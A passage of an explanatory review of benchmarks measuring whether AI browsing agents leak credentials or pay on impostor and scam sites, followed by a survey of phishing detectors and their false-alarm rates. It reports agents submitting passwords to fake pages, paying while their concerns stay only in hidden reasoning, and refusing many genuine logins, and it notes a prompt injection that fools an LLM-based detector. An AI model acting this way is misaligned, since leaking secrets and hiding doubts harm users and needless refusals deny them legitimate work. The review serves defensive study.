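Both companies sell protection against such attacks and chose which tests to publish. Their demonstrations are good evidence that these failures can happen in working products, but four tests and an unstated number of runs aren't enough to estimate how often they happen.

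### When the user asks for a login

Ahmed and colleagues published CredLeakBench in October 2026. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and government offices, and gave each agent made-up account details along with tools for opening pages and submitting forms. Software outside the agent recorded every submission, so the results don't rely on what the agent said it had done. Each phishing test had a genuine counterpart with the same service and kind of request, but the right address.

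In 512 of the tests, the user gave the agent an address and asked it to log in. In another 256, the user only asked the agent to look after an inbox, which contained one relevant message among unrelated ones. The leak rate is the share of phishing tests in which any account detail reached the wrong destination. A false refusal is a genuine test in which the agent submitted no form, whatever the reason.

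| Model | Leak rate, login requested | False refusals, login requested | Leak rate, inbox | False refusals, inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
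| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

These averages include conditions that helped the agent. When the user requested a login, half of the tests gave the agent the service's official domain or a tool that checked addresses against it. In a quarter of the tests, the user asked the agent to check the address first. With no added guidance, leak rates ranged from 31.2 percent for Sonnet 5 to 86.5 percent for Qwen. Those rates better represent a product whose developer has added no protection against impostor sites.

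Unexpectedly, six of the seven models leaked less when the user was in a hurry than when the user made a plain request. Opus's leak rate fell from 44.3 to 25.0 percent. Llama, the weakest model overall, leaked more. Perhaps the other six models associate urgency with fraud, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

Some fake sites followed the login page with a second page asking for identity or financial details. Agents that had submitted the login generally filled in the second page too.

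### Lookalike names and plain HTTP

One of the eight tricks in CredLeakBench uses the service's correct hostname rather than a lookalike, but the address begins with "http" instead of "https". Ahmed and colleagues count a password submitted there as a leak because the connection is not encrypted.

The models missed this trick more consistently than any other. The table gives leak rates for the tests with a requested login. The last column is the average rate for the six tricks that involve a wrong name or host: a misspelling, a wrong ending, a homograph, a misleading subdomain, an IP address, and a page whose brand doesn't match its host.

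| Model | Plain HTTP, correct host | Certificate warning | Right name, wrong ending | Average of the six wrong names or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 43.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.8% | 56.2% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 56.2% | 40.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.5% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
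| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.3% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Plain HTTP raises the overall average most for the careful models. It accounts for more than half of Sonnet 5's leaks, and excluding both plain HTTP and the certificate warning lowers that model's leak rate from 19.9 to 12.0 percent. Plain HTTP makes almost no difference to Llama's average.

However, the last column also mixes tests in which the agent had the official domain with tests in which it didn't. The published breakdowns don't separate them by trick, but they do allow a lower limit for agents without any guidance. Each trick appeared equally often. If *L* is a model's leak rate across all eight tricks, in percent, and we assume that it leaked on every plain HTTP page, its average over the other seven is:

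(8*L* − 100) / 7

Without guidance, *L* was 46.9 percent for Opus, which gives a limit of 39 percent. The limit is 21 percent for Sonnet 5 and at least 59 percent for each of the other five models. Plain HTTP therefore inflates the headline figures, but most leaks by unguided agents had another cause.

For every model except Llama, the wrong domain ending had the highest or joint-highest leak rate of the six wrong names or hosts. This makes sense because the services were fictional. A model can notice that a misspelled address doesn't match the name on the page, but it couldn't have learned from its training which ending an invented bank uses. Doppelganger's operators also used wrong domain endings for most of their early clones.

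The invented addresses may also have skewed the results, because even the genuine sites used endings reserved for examples. Some models may have distrusted these endings, which would increase false refusals, or learned to ignore odd endings, which would increase leaks.

### What the official domain changed

In phishing tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials 71.9 percent of the time when it had no guidance. General advice to act safely only lowered the rate to 70.3 percent. The rate fell to 22.4 percent when the model was given the official domain and told to compare it with the site's address before logging in. These instructions also reduced false refusals from 25.0 to 1.6 percent.

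GPT-5-mini appears to have barely judged addresses until it had something to compare them with. Its leak rate was exactly 37.5 percent for five of the six wrong names or hosts. That is also the share of tests that withheld the official domain and in which the user did not ask for a check (three quarters of one half). The model therefore probably submitted the login in nearly all of those tests and almost none of the others, whichever trick it faced.

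The mix of requests may also explain GPT-5-mini's refusals. Without guidance, it failed to log in to 25.0 percent of genuine sites, and a quarter of the requests came from wary users. When these users asked it to check an address but gave it nothing to check against, it seems to have refused to log in to both genuine and fake sites.

When given the official domain and the instruction, Opus leaked in 12.0 percent of tests and Sonnet 5 in 12.5 percent. One test in eight (12.5 percent) used plain HTTP. The two models probably caught almost every wrong hostname but still submitted passwords over an unencrypted connection because the hostname matched the official domain.

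The instruction helped smaller models less. Qwen still leaked in 54.7 percent of tests and Llama in 71.9 percent, and Llama also refused more genuine sites than before. Replacing the instruction with an address-checking tool lowered those leak rates to 39.1 and 62.5 percent. Even a correct answer from a tool is of limited use if the model can ignore it. A passkey, which is a login key tied to one site, removes the need for the model to compare addresses.

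### Minding an inbox and finding the real site

The leak rates for Opus fell from 31.2 to 1.8 percent when it had only an inbox to look after, but it also left 88.3 percent of genuine tasks undone. It had become less active, and there is little sign that it had become better at telling sites apart. Ahmed and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake in a measure called balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ((100 − leak rate) + (100 − false-refusal rate)) / 2

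An agent that logs in to every site or to none scores 50. Opus scored 81.1 when the user asked for a login and 54.9 in the inbox test. GPT-5-mini scored nearly the same in both, at 70.8 and 71.1.

"Undone" is a harsh word for some of these cases. The user had asked for help with email and never mentioned logging in, so an assistant that left a bill for the user to deal with could be behaving sensibly. That still counts toward the false-refusal rate, just as ignoring the bill does.

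In another set of tests, the agent received a phishing message about a matter that did need attention. It could find the real site's address in the stored account record or an earlier email. To pass, it had to enter the correct password at the real site and give no account details to the fake one. Earlier benchmarks such as AgentBait and LoginTrap tested whether a deceptive page could mislead an agent, but not whether the agent could then finish the task at the real site.

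GPT-5-mini did best, succeeding in 27.7 percent of the 672 cases where success was possible. It leaked in 10.4 percent and did neither in the rest. The other models succeeded in 0 to 13.5 percent. Opus never leaked but also never reached the genuine site.

But Opus flagged the problem to the user in 722 of 768 runs, which many people would prefer to an agent that logs in to their bank on its own initiative. The user's phrasing also made a large difference. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 54.2 percent of cases with a hurried user and in none with a wary one. The 27.7 percent therefore reflects both the agent's willingness to act and its ability to find the right site.

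GPT-5-mini succeeded more often when the account record held a full login address (38.1 percent) than when an old email gave only the official domain (17.3 percent). In 35 runs, Qwen both logged in at the genuine site and leaked data to the fake one, and in 12 of those runs it visited the genuine site first.

### Rebuilt scam sites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much wider range of impostor sites than fake login pages alone, including fake shops, investment schemes, prize draws, job offers and bank logins. Scam sites disappear quickly and archived copies often lack a working checkout, so the researchers rebuilt 363 sites reported by victims, authorities and watchdogs to run on their own computers. They also rebuilt 53 genuine sites. The collection covers 26 languages.

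Each test started the agent on the site with a user's request, such as buying a product or booking a rental. At every step, the agent received a screenshot, the page's address and a list of its elements. The researchers counted the agent as deceived if it took the final step, usually making a payment or submitting a secret, even if it voiced doubts. They counted the scam as detected if the agent stopped and warned the user.

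Many real scams show nothing wrong until the goods fail to arrive. To make the test fair, Wu and colleagues made sure that each site showed at least one telltale sign before the final step, such as a deposit that would not count towards the rent. About half of the original sites already had such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the others. A live scam site could well show less, and agents would then do worse than these figures suggest.

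| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, impersonation | Deceived, credential phishing | Genuine tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 10% | 6% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 11% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 11% | 8% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 14% | 10% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 13% | 4% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 23% | 8% | 100% |

The impersonation column includes sites that posed as regulators and pages that imitated computer warnings. The fake warnings deceived none of the models, while sites that posed as a particular brand or merchant deceived them 12 to 25 percent of the time. Investment fraud was the most successful large category, deceiving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 58 percent of cases, including on sites that promised impossible returns.

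A minority of the 363 sites accounted for most of the deceptions: 186 deceived no model, and 13 deceived all six. The sites that were hardest to detect looked like ordinary shops or services, asked for an ordinary payment and had a plausible domain under their own name. Checking the address would not expose such a site, just as it would not expose an invented news outlet.

The clearest difference was that agents went ahead in 28 percent of scams that asked for a payment but in only 2 percent of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 2 percent figure is lower than the one in the phishing column because the researchers labelled the type of scam separately from its final step. No agent submitted a password, code or wallet recovery phrase that the user had included in the request.

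Agents question payments less, perhaps because a payment is often what the user asked for. Some treated a spending limit in the request as approval for any fee below it, including fees the site had just introduced.

Recognising a test probably wasn't a major reason the models behaved well. In 70 percent of its runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was being tested, but excluding every run with such speculation changed no model's deception or detection rate by more than 8 percentage points.

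### Noticing a scam and paying anyway

When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, instead of giving them a task, the models identified 97 percent of the scam sites and 95 percent of the sites that had deceived them earlier. Depending on the model, they mislabeled 0 to 9 percent of the genuine sites as scams.

These figures probably overstate how well the models understand scams. The question raises the possibility of fraud, and some of the fake reviews and seals appeared only on the scam sites, so the models could easily use them to tell the groups apart. On a sample of 80 sites, the models pointed to such signs nearly every time but explained how the scam worked in only a third to a half of cases.

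Still, agents often paid even after recognising a problem. In 220 of the 492 runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before taking the final step. In 164 of those, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning, not in its messages to the user. Agents also rarely looked for more evidence. They opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details in only 13 of the 492 runs, and when the researchers let two models consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

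Adding the sentence "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details" to the user's request reduced deception by 24 percentage points and raised detection by 25 points across three models. On tasks that involved a payment, the deception rate fell from 34 to 2 percent. The models completed 154 of 159 genuine tasks with the warning, compared with all 159 without it.

Telling the same models that their payments were real and irreversible, without instructing them to check anything, had almost no net effect. Agents stopped in 77 runs where they had previously gone ahead, but went ahead in 61 where they had previously stopped.

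An earlier benchmark, *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026), also found that agents could notice a scam without stopping. It gave four models a user's card, password and US social security number and sent them to 91 fake sites. Without privacy guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave away critical data in 54.5 percent of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in 93.1 percent. Some of the sites also contained prompt injection, so impersonation alone cannot explain these rates.

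The strongest instruction told agents to pause before submitting anything and consider whether the site was safe. Roy and colleagues found that agents given this instruction still submitted critical data in 35.9 percent of the sessions where they voiced suspicion, compared with 66.1 percent of those where they didn't. A safeguard that triggers only when the agent voices suspicion would therefore miss many leaks.

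### Why the benchmarks disagree about passwords

Both large benchmarks tested GPT-5.6 Luna. In CredLeakBench, it gave away account details in 49.9 percent of the phishing tests where a login was requested, and in 83.3 percent without guidance. In ScamWorld, it fell for 6 percent of the credential-phishing sites and had the best overall record. The choice of models therefore can't explain the disagreement between the benchmarks.

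A more likely reason is that the fake pages were different. Most of those in CredLeakBench differ from the genuine page only in their address, whereas ScamWorld's sites were designed to look wrong somewhere before the final step. Agents might be good at spotting suspicious content but poor at spotting a fake page when only the address is wrong.

ScamWorld's own results partly support this reading. When Wu and colleagues hid the address, agents were deceived only 2 percentage points more often. Of the replies that flagged a site as suspicious, 3.2 percent cited the address alone, so the agents were evidently relying on the page itself. Of the 1,700 successful detections, 817 came before the researchers' decisive evidence was on screen, so the agents didn't always need it.

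However, the hidden-address test can't show what these agents would do with a perfect copy of a real site. If a page already looks suspicious, hiding its address will change little, even for an agent that reads addresses well. The test shows only that the agents didn't need the address on these sites.

The effect of caution in the two benchmarks is better evidence. ScamWorld's warning made agents much safer, though they completed five fewer genuine tasks, presumably because they could tell genuine sites from scams by looking more closely at the page. In CredLeakBench, wary users also reduced leaks in every model, but four of the five commercial models then refused 25 to 52 percent of the genuine logins. Looking more closely helped little when the fake and genuine pages were the same and the agent had no official domain to compare.

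Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a test that comes close to isolating the effect of the web address. In one of the benchmark's 30 workplace scenarios, a link to a shared document led to a Microsoft 365 login form on a lookalike of the company's own domain. The eight models averaged a safety score of 13 percent in this scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored best on the benchmark overall, submitted the real password and only then pointed out that the domain was wrong.

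Opus 4.6 could evidently read the address correctly but did so too late. After the researchers added a page of general security advice, including a rule to examine the domain before opening a link, every model scored 100 percent. A page of advice may therefore be enough to make an agent use an ability it already has. However, this is a single scenario from a company that sells a password manager. The score also counts warnings as well as withholding the password, so 13 percent safety does not mean an 87 percent leak rate.

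Some agents catch fake addresses without much help. Averaged over all the guidance conditions, Sonnet 5 leaked credentials on none of CredLeakBench's homographs and on 6.2 percent of its misspellings. Varonis found that its agent consistently identified attempts to imitate Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services, whose real domains a model is likely to have seen often in training. Performance is much less reliable when a disguised address is the only thing to judge, as Kong and colleagues found with twelve models.

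Other studies suggest that agents do not reliably catch suspicious content. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave computer-using agents harmless requests that led to trouble, including 64 tasks with phishing sites. Claude 4.5 Opus failed 57.8 percent of the phishing tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 75.0 percent, and six open models failed between 98 and 100 percent. The researchers thought many of the dangers in this part of the benchmark would be obvious to a person looking at the screen.

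Those rates are higher than a test with one attempt per task would give, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as failed if any run went wrong. The failure rate for single runs could be as low as a third of the reported figure, but for Opus that would still be at least 19 percent, well above the 4 to 10 percent in ScamWorld's phishing category. Ding and colleagues also tested older models. Newer models may be better at noticing suspicious pages, but the tests differ too much for the figures to prove it.

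How a product divides the work between models can also affect the failure rate. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out steps that GPT-5 had planned, the failure rate on the phishing tasks rose from 75.0 to 98.4 percent. In follow-up tests on a mix of harmful tasks, Sonnet refused less often when it received a list of small steps instead of the user's original request, because a step such as typing a username looks harmless without that context.

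According to its ICML abstract, *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* found that simple websites with no hidden text or injected commands got sensitive data from recent models, even after the researchers told the agents not to share it.

CredLeakBench and ScamWorld differ in more than their sites' addresses. In CredLeakBench, the user often chose the link and asked for the login, which could make the agent treat the destination as approved. Its agents worked with page text and a few simple tools, while ScamWorld's agents could also see the page. CredLeakBench's services were invented, so the models had not learned the real domains in training, whereas many of ScamWorld's scam sites copied real brands. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

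The available evidence suggests that agents can often compare an address with a known domain, but many do so only when they are given the domain and told to use it. On a careful copy of a bank's login page, the address is the only clue that the site is fake. For such a page, the leak rates in CredLeakBench are a better guide than ScamWorld's 2 percent, especially if the agent doesn't know the bank's real address.

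## How well do automatic detectors catch impostor sites?

In two large recent tests, well-known detectors missed more than four out of five phishing pages. Detectors still matter for browsing agents because a browser or harness can run one before the model sees a page, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the page is genuine, which it often gets wrong.

Detectors fall into three families. Blocklists hold addresses already identified as dangerous. Domain monitoring looks for suspicious names when people register them or obtain certificates for them. Page analysis examines the site itself. Its best-known form, reference-based detection, identifies which brand a page appears to represent and checks the page's address against that brand's real domains.

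### Blocklists

A blocklist operator collects suspicious addresses, checks them and lists the ones it confirms. Browsers then warn anyone who tries to open a listed page. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use the Google Safe Browsing blocklist.

In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared Google's list with 286,237 phishing addresses from the Anti-Phishing Working Group. The group pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Over five months, a program revisited each address every 30 minutes until the site went offline. Google listed 18.4 percent of the addresses, while OpenPhish, the best of seven other blocklists, listed 5.8 percent.

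Google took a median of 5.8 hours to list a site, but the average was 4.5 days because it listed a minority of sites very late. Even 5.8 hours is slow, because half of all the phishing sites were gone within 5.5 hours.

The researchers also report that 83.93 percent of sites were already down before Google detected them. They describe this figure in one passage as the share of Google's detections that came too late, and in another as the share of takedowns that happened sooner than Google's average detection time. If the second description is right, the figure exaggerates the problem, because half of Google's detections came much sooner than the average.

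Phishing sites do most of their harm early in an attack. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020), which tracked victims' visits to phishing sites, found that an average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and that detection came about nine hours after the first visit. An agent that handles email as soon as it arrives would be among the first to visit, when a blocklist is least likely to help.

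Google has since shortened one part of the delay. According to KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, browsers used to download a fresh copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes and can now check Google's own copy in real time. Google expected this to block 25 percent more phishing attempts, though a real-time check still can't catch a site that Google hasn't listed yet.

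### A vendor's test of AI browsers

Some AI browsers may not have used a blocklist. The security company LayerX took 100 recent phishing links from public feeds, opened them in five browsers, and counted how many each browser blocked. Microsoft Edge blocked 54, Chrome 47, and the AI browser Dia 46. Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, blocked 7 each. LayerX put its own product's accuracy at 98 percent.

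With only 100 links, the gap between Edge and Chrome could easily be chance, but the gap between Chrome and Comet is too large to be easily explained that way. Comet and Genspark stopped pages only because of connection errors, such as a faulty certificate, never because an address was on a blocklist. LayerX concluded that neither browser used Google's Safe Browsing list, although Comet's settings showed Safe Browsing as switched on.

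Chrome's 47 percent is much higher than the 18.4 percent that Lee and colleagues measured for Google's list. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. LayerX took its links from public feeds, which Google can presumably read too, but Google had no access to the feed used in the larger study.

LayerX sells protection against phishing, and its method favours products that block a lot, because it reports no test on genuine sites. A browser that blocked every page would have scored 100 percent. Its claim that users of Comet and Genspark are "up to 85% more" exposed also seems to be based on the number of pages blocked, when it should be based on the number let through. Those browsers blocked 85 percent fewer pages than Chrome (7 versus 47) but let through 75 percent more (93 versus 53).

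The test measured only whether the browser displayed the page. An agent in Comet might still have recognised some of the 93 pages as fakes, and an agent in Chrome would have had to judge the 53 that Chrome let through. LayerX ran the test when an OpenAI browser was only rumoured, so these products may have since changed.

### Watching for new names

New domains appear in registry records and new certificates in public logs, sometimes before a site has had any visitors. A monitoring program can search these records and logs for brand names and misspellings, then alert the brand's owner or have another program inspect the site. This way it can find impostors that nobody has reported yet. It will miss a copied login page on a hijacked site or a free hosting service, because the attacker registered no new domain.

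*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) shows how much time monitoring could save. Blocklists took a median of 16.3 days from registration to detect domains that attackers had registered themselves, and 86 days to detect legitimate domains that attackers had taken over. The median was 1.4 days for domains aimed at the US Postal Service and 440.4 days for those aimed at Microsoft. These figures don't show how long people were at risk, since a domain may sit unused for months before an attack. Domains lost their registration an average of about 11.5 days after detection.

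A newly registered domain is only weak evidence of an attack. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites two estimates. The internet company Akamai classed 20.1 percent of the newly registered domains it saw as malicious, while Palo Alto Networks classed 70 percent as malicious, suspicious or unsuitable for work. Under either estimate, blocking every new domain would shut out many legitimate businesses. It would also miss attackers who wait until a domain is no longer new, such as those behind the October 2026 news clones.

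The words in a domain name aren't enough to tell an impostor from a harmless site with a similar name, so a program usually has to look at the page. Chiba and colleagues found in ClaimMirage that reassuring words can even mislead a model that screens names.

### How reference-based detection works

Many earlier page-analysis tools learned from examples of phishing pages. *Phishpedia* (2021) notes that these tools need large labelled datasets and cannot explain their verdicts. They also become outdated as attackers change their pages. An impostor can copy a brand's whole website but normally cannot use its domain, and reference-based detection relies on this more stable difference.

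On the fake ExampleCorp payment page at example-login.test, a reference-based detector would work as follows:

1. Find the logo in a screenshot of the page, or the brand's name in its text.
2. Match the logo or name to a known brand, in this case ExampleCorp.
3. Look up the brand's real domains, in this case only example.com.
4. Compare the page's domain with them. Here, example-login.test does not match.
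5. Check whether the page asks for secrets such as a password or card number. This one does, so the detector raises an alarm.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPhish*, state the core of this method as a formula. Let *g(w)* be the brand that the detector recognises on page *w*, or ∅ if it recognises none, and let *D(b)* be the set of brand *b*'s real domains. Then:

*w* is phishing if *g(w)* = *b*, *b* ≠ ∅ and domain(*w*) ∉ *D(b)*; otherwise *w* is benign

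Ahmed and colleagues' membership test for account details has the same form, but in that test the service is known in advance. The detector has to infer the brand from a page that an impostor may have made. It can do this safely because it uses the logo only to decide which domains to look up, not as proof of who made the page. A more faithful copy can therefore make the impostor easier to detect.

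If the detector doesn't recognise ExampleCorp's logo, it classes the fake page as benign by default, just as it would class the real one. An agent therefore shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that a site is genuine.

### From Phishpedia to PhishLLM

Phishpedia matched logos against a list of 277 brands and raised an alarm whenever the domain didn't belong to the matched brand, without checking whether the page asked for sensitive information. This caused false alarms because legitimate websites also display other companies' logos, such as on a "Log in with Facebook" button.

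Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, added the missing check, whether a page asks for credentials, in a detector called PhishIntention. If a page has no form for credentials, PhishIntention clicks on likely buttons to see whether one leads to such a form. Of 29,496 pages labelled as phishing, 86.1 percent asked for credentials directly and another 11.2 percent linked to a page that did. In a two-month trial on live websites, PhishIntention found 1,942 phishing pages with 139 false alarms, while Phishpedia found 2,071 with 1,033. The new check therefore raised the share of alarms that were correct from 67 to 93 percent and lost few real detections.

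Both detectors still missed sites impersonating any brand outside their list, and attackers' targets change. Li and colleagues compared two collections of phishing pages gathered about three years apart. Only 118 of the 391 brands in the later collection also appeared in the earlier one, although differences in collection methods may explain part of the change.

One solution, DynaPhish, automatically added brands to the list as it encountered new logos. In a trial reported in *Knowledge Expansion and Counterfactual Interaction for Reference-Based Phishing Detection* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), it found on average nine times as many phishing pages. But it had to search the web while checking a page, which took more than ten seconds per page in the KnowPhish researchers' tests.

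Li and colleagues noticed that attackers kept targeting the same industries, such as banking and postal services, even as the individual brands changed. They therefore prepared a larger list in advance, collecting about 20,000 brands from Wikidata, a public database, including every bank it listed. They also used a language model to find brand names in a page's code, so their detector could recognise a page without a usable logo.

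To cover brands' additional genuine domains, their list also includes popular domains whose registration records name the same organisation, and the domains of parent companies and subsidiaries. This should prevent some false alarms, but only where the records name the owner.

*Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents PhishLLM, a detector with no fixed brand list. PhishLLM converts the logo on a page into a written description and prompts a language model for the brand's domain. Because the model's output may be made up, PhishLLM then searches for images of that domain's logo and accepts the domain only if one of them matches the logo on the page. Without this check, brand-recognition precision fell from 100 to 78 percent.

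In a 30-day test on 90,000 websites with new or renewed certificates, PhishLLM found 1,340 phishing pages. Two older detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, found 178 and 107.

PhishLLM can mistake an impostor's domain for a brand's second domain. If Google has indexed a domain, PhishLLM treats it as a genuine alias of the brand, on the grounds that phishing sites rarely last long enough to become popular. But Google also indexes sites that are neither popular nor genuine, and it has indexed some of Doppelganger's false articles. PhishLLM skips the index check for pages on known hosting services, but an impostor with an indexed domain would pass.

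A detector that uses a language model is also open to prompt injection. When researchers added a misleading instruction to pages that ask for credentials, the share that the detector recognised as asking for them fell by 89 percentage points. Marking the page's text as untrusted reduced the loss to 1 point. The test used one simple attack on one older model, GPT-3.5.

Later work has not removed the main constraints. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) notes that reference-based methods still depend on an up-to-date brand list, and *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes them as accurate but too computationally demanding for easy use in real time. The KnowPhish detector took about two seconds per page and PhishLLM about three, while Phishpedia took a fraction of a second. A wait of two or three seconds is long for a person opening a page, but may be tolerable for an agent that already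 pauses while its model processes each step.

### Real pages and AI-made pages

Detectors do worse outside the datasets their developers chose. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven visual detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages that imitated 270 brands. Overall, they performed 20.7 percent worse than their developers had reported. Some phishing pages had no logo, and some companies had changed their logos or layouts since the detectors' lists were made.

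The same test shows why a detection rate means little by itself. An older tool, PhishZoo, flagged 78.25 percent of the phishing pages, but it also flagged 93.2 percent of genuine pages and named the right brand for only 12.78 percent of the fakes.

AI-made pages create another problem for detectors that look for logos. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models imitate Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo pages, then ran Phishpedia on them. They compared the AI-made pages with 64 phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake sites.

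| Measure | AI-made pages (28,121) | Real phishing kits (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name in the page's text | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Recognisable brand logo | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Flagged by Phishpedia | 15.5% | 53.1% |

Most of the AI-made pages named the brand but lacked a recognisable logo, so Phishpedia had nothing to match. But Phishpedia flagged 87.5 percent of one model's Facebook imitations, 84.6 percent of which included the logo.

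The 15.5 percent figure overstates how easily a convincing fake escapes detection. People rated the pages' similarity to the originals at only 2.02 out of 5 on average, and one model mostly produced generic login pages. An agent might reject many of these pages for other reasons.

The logo figures are probably too low as well. The image-recognition service that checked for logos found none on any Wells Fargo page, even in the real kits, yet Phishpedia matched 9 of those 19 kits to the brand. The service may have been unable to recognise the Wells Fargo logo.

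The researchers tested only Phishpedia, which dates from 2021. Most of the pages had a brand name in their text, so a detector that also reads text, such as KnowPhish's, would probably have caught more of them, but nobody has reported that test.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms, because few of the pages that people and agents visit are impostors. Suppose one page in 1,000 is an impostor, and a detector catches 95 percent of impostors while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine pages. Among 100,000 pages, 100 are impostors, and the detector catches 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine pages. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are right.

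More generally, if *p* is the share of pages that are impostors, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Half of the alarms in this example would be right if the false-alarm rate fell from 1 percent to just under 0.1 percent.

This problem can be hard to see in published results because researchers often test on equal numbers of phishing and genuine pages. Li and colleagues used 5,000 of each. Their accuracy and recall figures are enough to calculate how many genuine pages each detector flagged, and so to estimate how reliable its alarms would be if only one page in 1,000 were an impostor.

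| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Genuine pages flagged | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms at 1 impostor in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention, 277 brands | 33.3% | 4 of 5,000 | 99.8% | 29% |
| Phishpedia, 277 brands | 40.2% | 17 of 5,000 | 99.2% | 11% |
| KnowPhish detector, about 20,000 brands | 86.9% | 96 of 5,000 | 97.8% | 4% |

The KnowPhish detector catches more than twice as many phishing pages as either of the others, but its alarms would be the least reliable in ordinary browsing. The estimate for PhishIntention is rough because it rests on only four false alarms. The genuine pages also came from popular domains, so the false alarm rate could differ on the smaller sites an agent might visit.

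A high detection rate from a balanced test should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate. *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of cooperating language models caught 98.2 percent of phishing pages in a test with 500 phishing and 500 genuine pages. Even one false alarm among the 500 genuine pages would be a rate of 0.2 percent, twice the rate at which half of the alarms would be correct in the example above.

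A detector's alarms are more likely to be right where impostors are more common. In a trial on sites with new or renewed certificates, PhishLLM found phishing pages at about 1.5 percent of the sites. At that rate, 59 percent of the alarms from the detector in the example would be right. A link in an unexpected email is probably riskier than an average page, so an alarm there deserves more weight.

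A false alarm can make a browsing agent refuse a legitimate task. If a task involves 20 genuine pages and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of such pages at random, an agent that stops at every alarm would fail the task 18 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^20). Running the detector only before the agent submits a password or payment would avoid most of these interruptions.

### Cloned news sites

A cloned newspaper doesn't ask for a password, so most of these detectors aren't designed to catch it. PhishIntention, PhishLLM and the KnowPhish detector would all class a typical Doppelganger article as benign, even if they recognised the masthead and knew the newspaper's real domain.

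Removing the password check would let the detectors flag clones, but it would also bring back the kind of false alarm that PhishIntention had eliminated, because news aggregators and companies' press pages often display newspapers' logos legitimately. The brand lists might also need more news outlets. News is not among the ten industries that Li and colleagues identified as common phishing targets, although a popular publisher could still get onto their list through a separate search for well-known organisations.

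Blocklists designed for phishing and malware offer little protection against false news. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) checked 2,672 domains, nearly all from lists of unreliable, satirical or misleading sites, and found that Google Safe Browsing flagged only two. An agent therefore cannot treat an address's absence from the blocklist as a sign of reliable news. A filter for new registrations would not have helped much either, because the domains had a median age of 14 years. Most of these sites publish under their own names, so the result doesn't show how many clones Google misses.

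Clones that show different pages to different visitors, as Doppelganger's did, can also evade a detector that visits them separately from the agent. To catch them, the detector would have to examine the same page the agent received.

Domain monitoring may work better against cloned newspapers, because it doesn't depend on a password form or on what the site shows a particular visitor. A publisher could search new registrations for its name and find domains that copy it exactly but have a different ending, as most of Doppelganger's early domains did, before they carried any articles. For an outlet with a short or ordinary name, such as Le Point, the search would also return many unrelated sites that someone would have to check.

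## Can agents be made better at judging a site?

Researchers have made agents more cautious in tests, either by training the model or by adding a second judge that reviews its actions. The gains are large for deceptive pop-ups and requests but much less certain for a faithful copy of a real site. None of the main defences was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked.

A second judge is worth trying because models can recognise a scam when asked about it directly and still fall for it during a task, as Wu, Liu and colleagues found in ScamWorld. A judge with no task to finish might keep some of that caution. But it would need to see more than the action itself. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of the programs that surround web agents, found that attacks through web pages break down into ordinary steps, such as clicking a button or filling in a visible field.

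### Checking each action against known facts

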